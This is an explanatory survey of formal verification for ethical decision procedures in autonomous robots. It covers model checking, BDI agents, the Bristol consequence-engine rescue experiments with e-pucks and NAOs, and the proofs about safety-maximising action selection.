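# Formal verification of ethical decision procedures in autonomous agents, and the limits of single-rule designs

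## What does it mean to verify an ethical decision procedure?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how computer systems can take right and wrong into account when they act. Some of its researchers build robots and programs, or "agents", around an ethical decision procedure, an explicit method for comparing options on ethical grounds and choosing among them. The method can be a single rule, such as always taking the action that is safest for people. It can also rank several principles or follow a theory from moral philosophy. In each case, someone has written the method precisely enough for a computer to run it and for a second program to check it.

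Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it for decades on computer hardware and communication protocols, but its application to ethics is much newer. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) described that work as only just begun and cited two papers.

### Implicit and explicit ethics

Machine ethics usually classifies machines into the four kinds that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 magazine article, gives everyday examples. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, such as a cash machine that checks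 the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles and works out what they require in a given situation. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

For verification, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An engineer could prove, for example, that a cash machine never pays out more than the account holds, but that would be a proof about sums of money. The designer did the ethical thinking, and no step in the program compares an honest action with a dishonest one. In an explicit agent, the options, their predicted harms and the order of priorities exist as data, so a checker can test whether the agent always chose the option that its own principles rank best. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, read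 Moor as requiring explicit agents to be able to justify their choices, which means much the same thing.

An explicit agent need not have hand-written principles. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire its ethics through neural network training. But a checker needs symbolic input, and Charisi and colleagues note that learned content must be translated into symbols before a checker can verify it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) still describes symbolic designs as often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned ones as typically easier to scale.

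### Where the decision sits

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes the layered design that most of the verified systems share. Sensors and motors form the bottom layer. Control software above them handles continuous quantities such as speed and heading, and an agent at the top makes the discrete choices. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the agent picks the destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent steps in again only if something breaks or the situation changes.

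The agent is usually a BDI agent, a program whose decisions are written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These terms are programming conventions, and a "belief" is an entry in a data store that a sensor or another program can add or delete. A typical rule, paraphrased from an example by Fisher and colleagues, is that if the goal is to eat, and the agent believes that it has money and no food, then it should go to the shop, buy food, go home and eat.

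This division of labour makes exhaustive checking possible. A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the agent rarely receives them directly. It receives yes-or-no alerts about whether a threshold has been reached, and a handful of such alerts has only finitely many combinations.

An ethical governor is a separate component that vetoes or reorders an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Dennis and Fisher report that the field generally credits the first implementation to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who published it in 2009. Their governor, designed for autonomous weapons, intercepted any proposal to use lethal force, assembled the evidence about the situation in logical form, and used it to test the proposal against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It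 blocked any proposal that broke a prohibition or that no obligation called for. For the rest, it looked for the combination of weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. The designers stated that they assumed the system could tell combatants from civilians, and their case studies supplied that information. Later uses of governors include monitoring conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers, and filtering a robot's actions through a consequence engine, which simulates each one in advance.

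### How model checking works

The most common technique for verifying such agents is model checking, which automatically searches all the states a model can reach to test whether a stated property always holds. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field in 1981, as their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, describes.

The procedure starts from a model made up of states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of, and a transition is a possible step from one state to another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for agents built on language models, gives the standard form: a finite set of states, one or more starting states, the transitions, and a label on each state listing the basic facts that are true there. The property to be checked is a precise statement in logic that the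 system must satisfy. The checker follows every transition from every starting state, recording the states it has visited, until it finds no new ones. Many tools negate the property and search for a run of the system that makes the negation true. If no such run exists, the property holds in every case the model allows. If one does, the tool returns it step by step as a counterexample, so the engineer can see how the failure happened.

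Two symbols do most of the work in the properties that researchers have checked on ethical agents:

- □p means "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- B(r, p) means "agent r believes p": p is among r's stored beliefs at that moment.

The remaining signs are those of ordinary logic: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then".

A very small case shows the whole method. A robot r has two actions, a and b. A predictor marks each one as harmful or harmless, and the robot stores the marks as beliefs. The requirement is that r should choose a harmful action only if the other is harmful too. For action a, this reads:

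□((B(r, chosen(a)) ∧ B(r, harmful(a))) → B(r, harmful(b)))

The same formula with a and b swapped covers the other action. The programmer gives the robot the rule "take a if it is harmless, otherwise take b." The model then has nine states: a start, four possible predictions, and the choice that follows each prediction. In the first five, the robot has not yet chosen an action, so the property holds trivially. The table shows the other four, along with the result for a faulty rule.

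| Prediction for a | Prediction for b | Sound rule takes | Property | Faulty rule takes | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | a | holds | a | holds |
| harmless | harmful | a | holds | a | holds |
| harmful | harmless | b | holds | a | **fails** |
| harmful | harmful | b | holds | a | holds |

A programmer could produce the faulty rule by writing two sensible instructions, "take a, because it is quicker" and "avoid harm where possible", and mistakenly giving speed the higher priority. In the counterexample, the robot starts, the predictor marks a harmful and b harmless, and the robot takes a. The mistake has no visible effect in the other three cases.

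Dennis's keynote paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, which has the same title as the 2013 article, gives a practical example. An agent should stop if it believes there is an obstacle and follow a path if it believes there is one. If the path rule is mistakenly given priority, the agent behaves well until it detects an obstacle and a path at once, and then it keeps driving. Dennis describes this as typical of the errors the method finds.

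### Other ways to check

Deductive proof represents the system as a formula and derives the property from it by rules of inference, without enumerating states. It can therefore cover infinitely many states, though it usually needs an expert to guide it. Testing runs the system only on selected cases. A tester who tried three rows of the table but not the third would have passed the faulty rule. But testing can cover things that logic handles badly, such as motors and real sensors, and Charisi and colleagues expect it to remain crucial wherever a system interacts with the physical world.

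One weakness of model checking is that the model may differ from the program that eventually runs. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, avoided part of this problem by checking the program directly. Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs a BDI agent on a modified Java virtual machine. The machine records every point at which events could have gone differently, returns to each one and tries the alternatives, while AJPF reads the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. The check happens before deployment, so it can cover the agent's actual code without slowing the agent down, which *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) lists as an advantage.

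Such a check uses the real agent but models its world as a Java program. AJPF checks only whether a property holds. To find out how likely a bad outcome is, researchers can export the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which attaches probabilities to transitions and calculates the chance of reaching a given state.

Simplifying an agent's environment makes exhaustive checking faster but can hide faults. Dennis reports a check on a cruise-control agent that receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. With all sixteen combinations possible at every step, the check took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. It took about eight minutes and covered 1,677 states once the researchers assumed that drivers never press both pedals together and accelerate only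 when it is safe. They then deliberately changed the program so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated dangerously. TheSimplified check passed this faulty version, while the full check failed it. A monitor running alongside a motorway simulation detected when the driver broke the assumption, so Dennis recommends combining simplified checks with monitoring at runtime.

### Verification and validation

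Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Whether the specification is the right one is a separate question, called validation. In the last row of the toy robot's table, both actions are harmful and the sound rule takes b. If a would bruise someone and b would kill them, the robot has done something terrible, but the property still holds because it doesn't distinguish between degrees of harm. Further searching would not reveal this flaw, so someone has to find it by reading the property.

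Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a real governor in this position. It ranked a robot's possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They used the laws as a test code of ethics and knew their shortcomings. They isolated the governor from the rest of the robot and gave it two or three candidate tasks at a time, with every possible combination of verdicts on those tasks. For the law on protecting humans, the verdict on each pair was that the first task was better, the second was better or the two were equal. Using AJPF, they confirmed that whenever the governor chose a task that broke the law on self-preservation, every alternative broke one of the two higher-priority laws. Dennis and Fisher add that this did not validate the laws,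 since nobody had established that the ranking matched the values of the people concerned. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes earlier work on verified ethical planning with similar care, as proving that an agent picks the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy.

### Why the proofs concern beliefs

The properties above describe what the robot believes about harm, not whether harm occurs. Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. The first is that no model of the physical world is exact, so nobody can prove what an action will cause. The second is a comparison with people. We regard a person as acting safely if they take account of the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can. A safety case for an aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will do this, whereas an agent's choices can be inspected. The aim is to show that the agent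 never knowingly chooses a dangerous option, so that any accident would result from mistaken beliefs about the world.

One of their examples is a robot searching rubble for earthquake survivors. The verified property is:

□(B(r, can_leave) → (B(r, found) ∨ B(r, area_empty)))

The robot concludes that it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a survivor, it may leave that person behind without having made an error by this standard.

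This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A robot whose sensors never registered harm would satisfy "never choose what you believe to be harmful", and Arkin's governor would be only as reliable as its information about who is a civilian. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and treat the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate question that calls for other methods. If engineers can show independently that the rescue robot's sensors detect people reliably and that its motors do what the agent commands, they can combine these results with the verification to reach a stronger conclusion, that either the robot will find the survivor or the area really is empty.

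## How does a robot choose the safest action?

The simplest ethical decision procedure that researchers have run on real robots is safety-maximising action selection. The robot uses a simulator to predict the outcome of each available action and how harmful it would be. It then takes the action with the least harmful outcome, giving people's safety priority over its own.

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed the design. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalls thinking a moral machine was impossible until 2014. He changed his mind because of a simple case in which someone sees a stranger about to walk into a hole in the pavement. The observer will usually step in, and can do so only because people can predict what happens next. Engineers already used simulators to predict how robots would behave when testing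 control programs, and a few earlier robots had carried simulators of themselves to plan a route or recover from damage. The Bristol group used such a simulator to predict harm to someone else.

### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called this component a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it, and repeats one cycle:

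1. A tracker supplies the current positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. The engine takes one possible action and simulates the robot carrying it out while the others continue on their way.
3. An evaluator gives the outcome a danger score for the robot and another for each of the others.
4. Once the engine has tried every action, a layer of safety and ethical logic compares the scores and tells the controller which actions to prefer.

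In one worked example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. The suggested scores are 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a low-speed collision, which is unsafe but probably not serious, and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, human falls |
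| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot collides with human, neither falls |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, human falls |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot keeps the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it keeps the action or actions with the least dangerous outcome for the human.

Applied to the table, it works like this:

- **The condition.** The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the condition fails and the robot skips the first branch.
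- **The "otherwise" branch.** The lowest score for the human is 4, and only "ahead right" has it. The robot moves right and bumps into the human before the human reaches the hole.

The robot's own scores do not affect this choice. Based on those scores alone, it would have turned left or stood still, as it does whenever the human's four scores are equal. This happens when the human is walking somewhere else, so all four scores are 0, and when the human will fall whatever the robot does, because four scores of 10 also count as "equally safe".

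Read literally, the rule allows the robot to move into the hole even when this benefits nobody. Suppose the human is standing safely to the robot's right, so that only a collision could hurt them. The four actions then score 0, 0, 4 and 0 for the human. Because the scores differ, the "otherwise" branch applies and keeps the three actions that score 0. One of these is "ahead", which sends the robot into the hole. The version that Dennis and colleagues later model-checked avoids this by also filtering the remaining actions by their outcome for the robot.

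### Rescues with e-pucks

The group tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small, simple wheeled robots. One, the ethical robot, had the engine, and another stood in for the human. The stand-in drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles that its infra-red sensors picked up, but it could not detect the hole. The hole was virtual, a 60 cm square in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The ethical robot could rescue the stand-in only by getting in its way, so that the stand-in's obstacle avoidance made it turn aside.

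Much of the system was outside the robot. A motion-tracking system supplied the positions, a laptop ran the simulator and the engine, and the researchers had programmed the arena into the simulation beforehand. The experiments therefore tested how the system chose between outcomes, with almost no test of perception.

The engine started over every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half second it could simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Each action was a move to a point on a six-by-five grid. The grid covered a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and some of its points were inside the hole.

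On its own, the robot always steered around the hole, although the hole lay on the direct route to its goal. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route, intercepted the stand-in and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not report how many runs either test had.

They then added a second stand-in, with both starting at the same distance from the hole and pointing towards it. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, breaks down the 33 runs:

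| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot thus saved at least one in about 58% of runs. This figure is a poor measure of the rule's quality, because the rule can't choose between two people in equal danger. Noise determined the choice, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment. The engine therefore sometimes detected danger to one stand-in before the other, and the robot set off after that one. If it finished quickly, it had just enough time to reach the other.

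In some failures, the robot had time to rescue one of the stand-ins. The videos showed it starting towards one, turning almost at once towards the other, and losing the seconds it needed. Winfield calls this dithering. It happens because the engine keeps no record of its last decision, so it compares two nearly equal options from scratch every half second. This lack of memory helps when there is only one stand-in. The simulation wrongly assumes that the stand-in travels in a perfectly straight line, but restarting from measured positions keeps the error small as the robots approach each other.

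Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-break, but they left it out because they held that such a rule needs an ethical basis, which engineers should not supply. That is a fair reason not to rank the two stand-ins, but the robot could have stopped wavering without ranking them. A reader of the blog post quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which robots settle an exact tie at random and then stick to the choice. Such a rule favours neither stand-in and still leaves the robot time to rescue one.

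### What the robots actually computed

Dennis and colleagues explain that the e-pucks' program scored each action instead of running the if-then rule. The score was a weighted sum of four things: how close the action took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered a stand-in, and how close it took the robot to the stand-ins. The robot then took the action with the highest score. The program used a formula because thirty grid points are too many for a designer to score by hand, unlike four tailored actions. Closeness to a stand-in carried more weight than closeness to the goal, but it counted only when the simulation showed danger.

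The danger scores from the table are enough to show when a sum and the rule agree. Let h be the human's score for an action, r the robot's score, and w the number of times more heavily the human's score counts. The robot takes the action with the smallest total:

total danger = w × h + r

With w = 1, "ahead right" totals 8, "ahead left" and "stand still" total 10 each, and "ahead" totals 20. Choosing the lowest total gives "ahead right", as the rule does.

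Now suppose that blocking the human would also tip the robot into the hole, so that "ahead right" scores 4 for the human and 10 for the robot. Under the rule, the robot ignores its own score and still rescues the human. Adding the scores gives 14 for the rescue and 10 for standing still, so a robot that uses the sum stands still and the human falls. If the human's score counts double, the totals become 18 for the rescue and 20 for standing still, and both methods choose the rescue.

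If 0, 4 and 10 are the only possible scores, any w above 2.5 will always put the human first, because the smallest difference between two outcomes for the human is 4 and the largest for the robot is 10. Dennis and colleagues report that the Bristol group did choose weights that reproduced the rule's vetoes. But this guarantee requires scores that come in steps. If danger to the human can vary continuously, then whatever the weight, a large difference for the robot will outweigh some small difference for the human. Adding more terms, such as distance to the goal, raises the weight needed. A weighted sum is also harder to check than an if-then rule, where the priority is explicit, because someone has to test the weights against every combination of scores.

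The sum has one advantage over the rule as written, because any positive weight on the robot's own safety stops it from driving into the hole when the human stands safely to one side.

### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

By 2015 the group had switched to NAOs, humanoid robots that can speak and gesture. Winfield (2015) says one reason was that NAOs are suitable for research on how people and robots interact. They had almost nothing in common with the earlier robots, so Dieter Vanderelst rebuilt the engine from scratch.

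The new robots followed Asimov's three laws, which first appeared in his 1942 story *Runaround*:

1. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must preserve itself, as long as this breaks neither of the other two.

The e-puck rule already resembled Asimov's First and Third Laws but did not cover orders. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), Vanderelst and Winfield chose the laws because they are about robots and their dealings with people, unlike general theories such as utilitarianism. They used the laws only to show that the engine could enforce a given code. In their preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), they doubt that the laws would suit many, if any, practical applications, and expect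 each field of use to need its own ethics. They argue that it may be easier to say what makes a good driver than what makes a good person.

The arena held two small tables, A and B, and the researchers declared one dangerous in each experiment. About once a second, the ethical robot worked out which table the other NAO was facing and assumed it would walk there in a straight line. The ethical robot then considered up to five destinations: the two tables and three points along the other robot's path. It dropped any it could not reach in time. For each of the rest, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

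The engine converted each robot's final distance from the danger, d in metres, into a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This S-shaped curve gives about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, which means ending up within about 36 cm of the danger, it alone determines the action's value, as the First Law requires. Above that threshold, the value depends on the robot's own safety and on obedience. Obeying an order counts as +1 and ignoring it as −1. The robot's own safety can't outweigh this difference, so the Second Law outranks the Third. The published NAO formula is an if-then switch with a sum in one branch, although Dennis and Fisher describe both Bristol engines as weighted sums.

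Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments of five trials each. They used the same code throughout and changed only the robots' goals, the orders and the location of the danger.

| Other robot | Order | What the ethical robot did | What this tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays put | none | gave up its dangerous goal for the safe table | Third Law |
| stays put | go to the dangerous table | went there | Second Law over Third |
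| walks towards danger | none | blocked its path, then went to its own goal | First Law over Third |
| walks towards danger | go to the safe table | blocked its path, then carried out the order | First Law over Second |

The robot behaved as the laws require in all four cases. When it blocked the robot it was protecting, it came closer to the danger than that robot did. The conditions were favourable, though, because the "human" walked at no more than 3 cm per second, against the ethical robot's 8, and reliably stopped when something stood in its way.

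The robots' ethical behaviour also depended on which destinations were available, because no selection rule can choose a rescuing action that is not among the options. The e-puck engine had evaluated every point on its grid, but the NAO engine evaluated only a handful, including three from which the robot could block someone. Dennis and Fisher conclude that the controller proposing these options was already using ethical considerations implicitly.

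The robot again had trouble when two people were in danger. In tests that the preprint describes, two stand-ins for people walked towards two dangerous tables at different speeds. A sensible rescuer would stop the one nearest to danger and then try to stop the other. The robot instead went to the slower one, which was farther from danger. It chose the single action that gave the highest total predicted safety for both, and a walker stopped far from danger adds more to that total than one stopped close to it. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this behaviour and took it as an argument for formal verification.

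The dithering also recurred in trials with NAO robots. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports five trials in which two stand-ins headed for danger. In three of them, the robot set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". The published NAO engine required the best option to beat the next best by at least 0.2 before it intervened. Such a margin filters out small fluctuations in the scores, but it does not commit the robot to a rescue it has begun.

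### What later robots have added

All of this is early work. Winfield describes the 2014 e-puck as, to his knowledge, the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, although he and Vanderelst credit Michael and Susan Anderson in a 2017 paper with putting ethical principles on a physical robot in 2010.

The Bristol group's follow-ups were small. In one variant, the ethical robot called out "danger!" and held back if the other robot replied that it had understood. In another experiment, an e-puck used the engine to protect itself while crossing a corridor among five randomly moving robots. Its route was slightly longer, but none of them came within its safety radius. When two robots with engines moved towards each other, four of five runs went smoothly. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight on, and both turned into the same space before resolving the conflict.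 A 2019 NAO system moved the ethical choice into a BDI agent so that researchers could model-check it. In 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

Researchers have since adapted Asimov's laws for robots built on large language models. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system that runs a fleet of more than 20 robots under a written "Robot Constitution", whose basic rules adapt the laws. A language model uses these rules as instructions when it proposes and screens tasks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that roboticists in 2009 thought the laws could not be programmed because they were in English, an obstacle that language models have removed. Its method generates rules from data instead of starting with abstract laws, and one generated constitution raised agreement with the desired behaviour from 68.7% to 80.6%.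 But a model that applies a rule written in English has no explicit scores or ordering for a checker to inspect.

The closest recent work to the rescue experiments tests perception. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) showed AI models 287 generated videos of accidents and asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, differed from the human answer by less than 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of it in 56% of videos. The e-puck robot did not have to make this judgement from images, because its simulator already contained the hole.

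Robots on the market tend to respond more simply. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, and adds that the feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Stopping protects people from the robot itself, but in the example of the hole, standing still is one of the actions that let the human fall.

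## What has been proved about a robot that maximises safety?

The Bristol trials covered only situations the researchers had set up, so they could not show that a consequence engine would always choose well. In 2015 Dennis and colleagues tried to settle the question by rebuilding the e-puck engine in a form a model checker could search.

The original program was unsuitable for verification because it was written in Python, whereas AJPF checks Java, and because it mixed the ethical scores with ordinary route-finding in a single formula. The researchers therefore designed a small language for describing consequence engines and rebuilt the system in it, which took less than a week. The new engine follows Winfield's if-then rule more closely than the weighted sum that ran on the robots did. The proofs therefore apply to the rule in its new implementation, not to the program that drove the e-pucks.

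### The engine's parts and its two steps

Formally, the engine is a list of eight items:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ce, ag | the names of the engine and of the agent it serves |
| ξ | the environment, real or simulated, which can predict the result of an action |
| A | the actions available now |
| An | the same actions, each with its predicted outcomes attached |
| SA | the actions that the engine keeps as the most ethical |
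| EP | the order of priority among types of actor, such as humans before robots |
| f | a number for the severity of each outcome |

The engine works in two steps. It first runs the simulator on every action in A and records in An what would happen to each type of actor, for example that a human would end up in the hole.

In the second step, it evaluates the outcomes. For a type of actor h and an action a, it adds up the severity of everything predicted to happen to actors of that type:

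harm(h, a) = sum of f(o) over all outcomes o for h under a

It then keeps the actions with the lowest total. From any set of actions S, it keeps:

keep(h, S) = {a in S : harm(h, a) ≤ harm(h, b) for every b in S}

The engine applies this filter to the available actions for the highest-ranked type of actor, then to the remaining actions for the next type. With humans ranked above robots, the result is SA = keep(robot, keep(human, A)). If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

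Suppose a robot near several people has four possible actions, and the severities are the same as in the earlier example, with 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Action | What happens to people | Human total | What happens to the robot | Robot total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | one falls | 10 | nothing | 0 |
| b | one falls | 10 | collides | 4 |
| c | two are in collisions | 8 | falls | 10 |
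| d | two are in collisions | 8 | collides | 4 |

The lowest human total is 8, so the first round keeps c and d. The second round compares their robot totals, 10 and 4, and keeps d, in which the robot bumps into two people and nobody falls.

Now suppose that c and d would each involve a third person in a collision. Their human totals rise to 12, so the first round keeps a and b instead, and the second keeps a. The robot stays safe and lets someone fall into the hole, because three collisions count as worse than one fall. This result follows from the scores of 4 and 10 and the choice to add them, even if nobody decided that it was right. A designer who disagreed could raise the score for a fall, but if up to n people might be in collisions, that score would have to exceed 4n.

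The Verifiable Autonomy project's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), a log of the programming work, records that an earlier version of the engine judged each action by its worst outcome for humans instead of adding the outcomes up. Under that rule, a fall was worse than any number of collisions, but two falls were no worse than one, so saving one of two people was rated no better than saving neither. Dennis switched to adding on 1 October 2014 so that the robot would save one person when it could not save both. In the group's simulated world, the chance of a fall for the person now called human 1 dropped from 1/8 to zero.

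The order of priority applies to types of actor, so the engine treats all humans alike. However, the program does not enforce this, so a designer could rank one person above another by defining a type with a single member.

### Two people and a hole on a grid

That simulated world was a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The group used a grid because the checker needs a finite number of states. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side, and the robot's goal lay beyond the hole. At each time step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The simulator predicted that the robot would fall if its path crossed the hole, and collide with a human if its path crossed that human's square. It also predicted that a human standing next to the hole would fall in.

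AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that humans never fell into the hole, because in some runs one did. The hole sometimes lay directly between the robot and the person in danger, so the robot would have fallen in before reaching them.

Dennis and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker property that did hold. They gave the robot two extra pieces of information, whether a human was in danger and whether there was a safe path to that human. Neither affected its behaviour, but the checker could now refer to them. For human 1, the property is:

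□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, fallen(h1)))

In words, whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never later believe that human 1 has fallen. The brackets in the published formula are ambiguous, and Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, states the property as a condition on the whole run: if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, that human does not fall.

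The same property held for human 2, partly by luck. If both humans reach the edge of the hole together, the robot can save only one, so the other would be expected to fall even if the robot has a safe path to them. In this grid, though, whenever both humans reached the edge together, the hole was between the robot and human 2, so there was no safe path and the property did not require the robot to save human 2.

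The cause was the robot's first move. The humans started away from the hole, so the robot initially detected no danger and headed for the safe square nearest its goal. Several squares were equally near, and the program always picked the same far corner, from which the hole blocked the way to human 2. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it could not account for the blocked route when choosing the move. A random choice among the equally near squares would have given a different result.

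The group exported the model to PRISM, the probabilistic checker, to measure the risk. The 2015 paper reports that human 1 never fell and that human 2 fell with probability 0.71875, which is 23/32. But the log of the Verifiable Autonomy project shows that the query behind that number was for the probability that human 2 *never* falls. The paper therefore appears to have reported the probability of not falling as the probability of falling, which would be 9/32, or about 28%.

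Neither number can be compared with the e-puck result, where the robot saved at least one stand-in in about 58% of runs. The simulated robot could cross the whole arena in one step, which makes rescue far easier. The simulated humans moved at random, whereas the e-puck stand-ins drove steadily towards the hole. Human 2's risk came from how the program happened to break a tie.

### Checking the engine without a world

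Because the grid results depend on the grid, Dennis and colleagues also studied the engine alone, replacing the grid with arbitrary predictions. The engine had to choose among four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each action could be predicted to have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four actions together. AJPF explored every combination. According to the project's log, checking one property took almost two hours.

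AJPF can refer only to an agent's mental states, and the engine had none. The group therefore made it store the predictions and its final selection as beliefs. They then proved this property, where sel(a₁) means that a₁ is among the actions the engine selects:

□((B(ce, sel(a₁)) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a₁, human(hole)))) → (B(ce, outcome(a₂, human(hole))) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a₃, human(hole))) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a₄, human(hole)))))

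If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, then it predicts the same for every other action.

The matching property for the robot is longer, because there are more good reasons to let the robot fall. For each alternative a₂, a₃ and a₄, it requires one of three things:

□((B(ce, sel(a₁)) ∧ B(ce, outcome(a₁, robot(hole)))) → for each other action aᵢ: (B(ce, outcome(aᵢ, human(hole))) ∨ B(ce, outcome(aᵢ, robot(hole))) ∨ B(ce, outcome(aᵢ, human(collision)))))

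The engine may sacrifice the robot only if each alternative would put a human in the hole, put the robot there too, or involve a human in a collision.

Both results follow from the severities of 4 and 10. An action with a human in the hole has a human total of at least 10, and one without has at most 4, so the first round removes the harmful action if any alternative keeps the human out of the hole. The check confirms that the program applies this reasoning correctly in all 65,536 cases.

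The proof does not cover the three collisions. The check was exhaustive over its model, but each action in the test environment led to at most one human fall and one human collision, so the totals could not build up as they do in a crowd. With three people present, the first property is false. The engine would choose an action that puts one person in the hole, for a total of 10, over one in which three people are in collisions and nobody falls, for a total of 12.

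### A verified decision module on a NAO

The engine that the group checked in the 2015 work differed from the one that ran on robots. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed this difference by building a NAO system with verification in mind, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They say they believe it is the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote "in a simple laboratory test scenario".

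The system adds an ethical layer to an ordinary controller, between the part that proposes tasks, such as walking to an object, and the part that turns a task into movements. The layer has four modules:

- **Simulation module.** It predicts where the robot and the human would end up under each task, and measures how far each would be from danger and how far the robot would be from its objective.
- **Planner module.** It proposes rescues. If every task from the controller would leave the human too close to danger, the planner adds three points on the human's predicted path: the earliest one that the robot can reach in time, and two more at equal intervals beyond it.
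- **Ethical decision module.** It compares the tasks and selects one.
- **Ethical black box.** This recorder logs positions, options, measurements, beliefs and the outcome of each comparison, all with timestamps, so that people can reconstruct a decision later.

In the earlier NAO engine, the controller had to supply candidate points from which the robot could block someone. Moving that task into the ethical layer leaves the controller unchanged, and the layer searches for a rescue only when one is needed. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's method is still a rule of thumb made for this arena.

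The decision module replaces the earlier engine's numerical formula with logic. It compares tasks in pairs, using Asimov's laws as a test code. It chooses the task that keeps the human safer. If the two tie, it chooses the one that better carries out the human's order, and if they still tie, the one that keeps the robot safer. Two extra rules break any remaining ties. When the human is far from danger, the robot chooses to reach the blocking point early and wait there, to allow for errors in its predictions. When the human is close to danger, it chooses the shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over.

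Each measure has a threshold, and all values on the good side of it count as equal. With a danger threshold of 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the human 1.6 metres from danger ties with one that leaves them 2.5 metres away. Below the threshold every difference counts, so 1.0 metre is better than 0.8. This keeps small sensor errors from changing the robot's choice, but it also makes the thresholds part of the robot's ethics, because a robot with a larger threshold for its own danger is more likely to protect itself.

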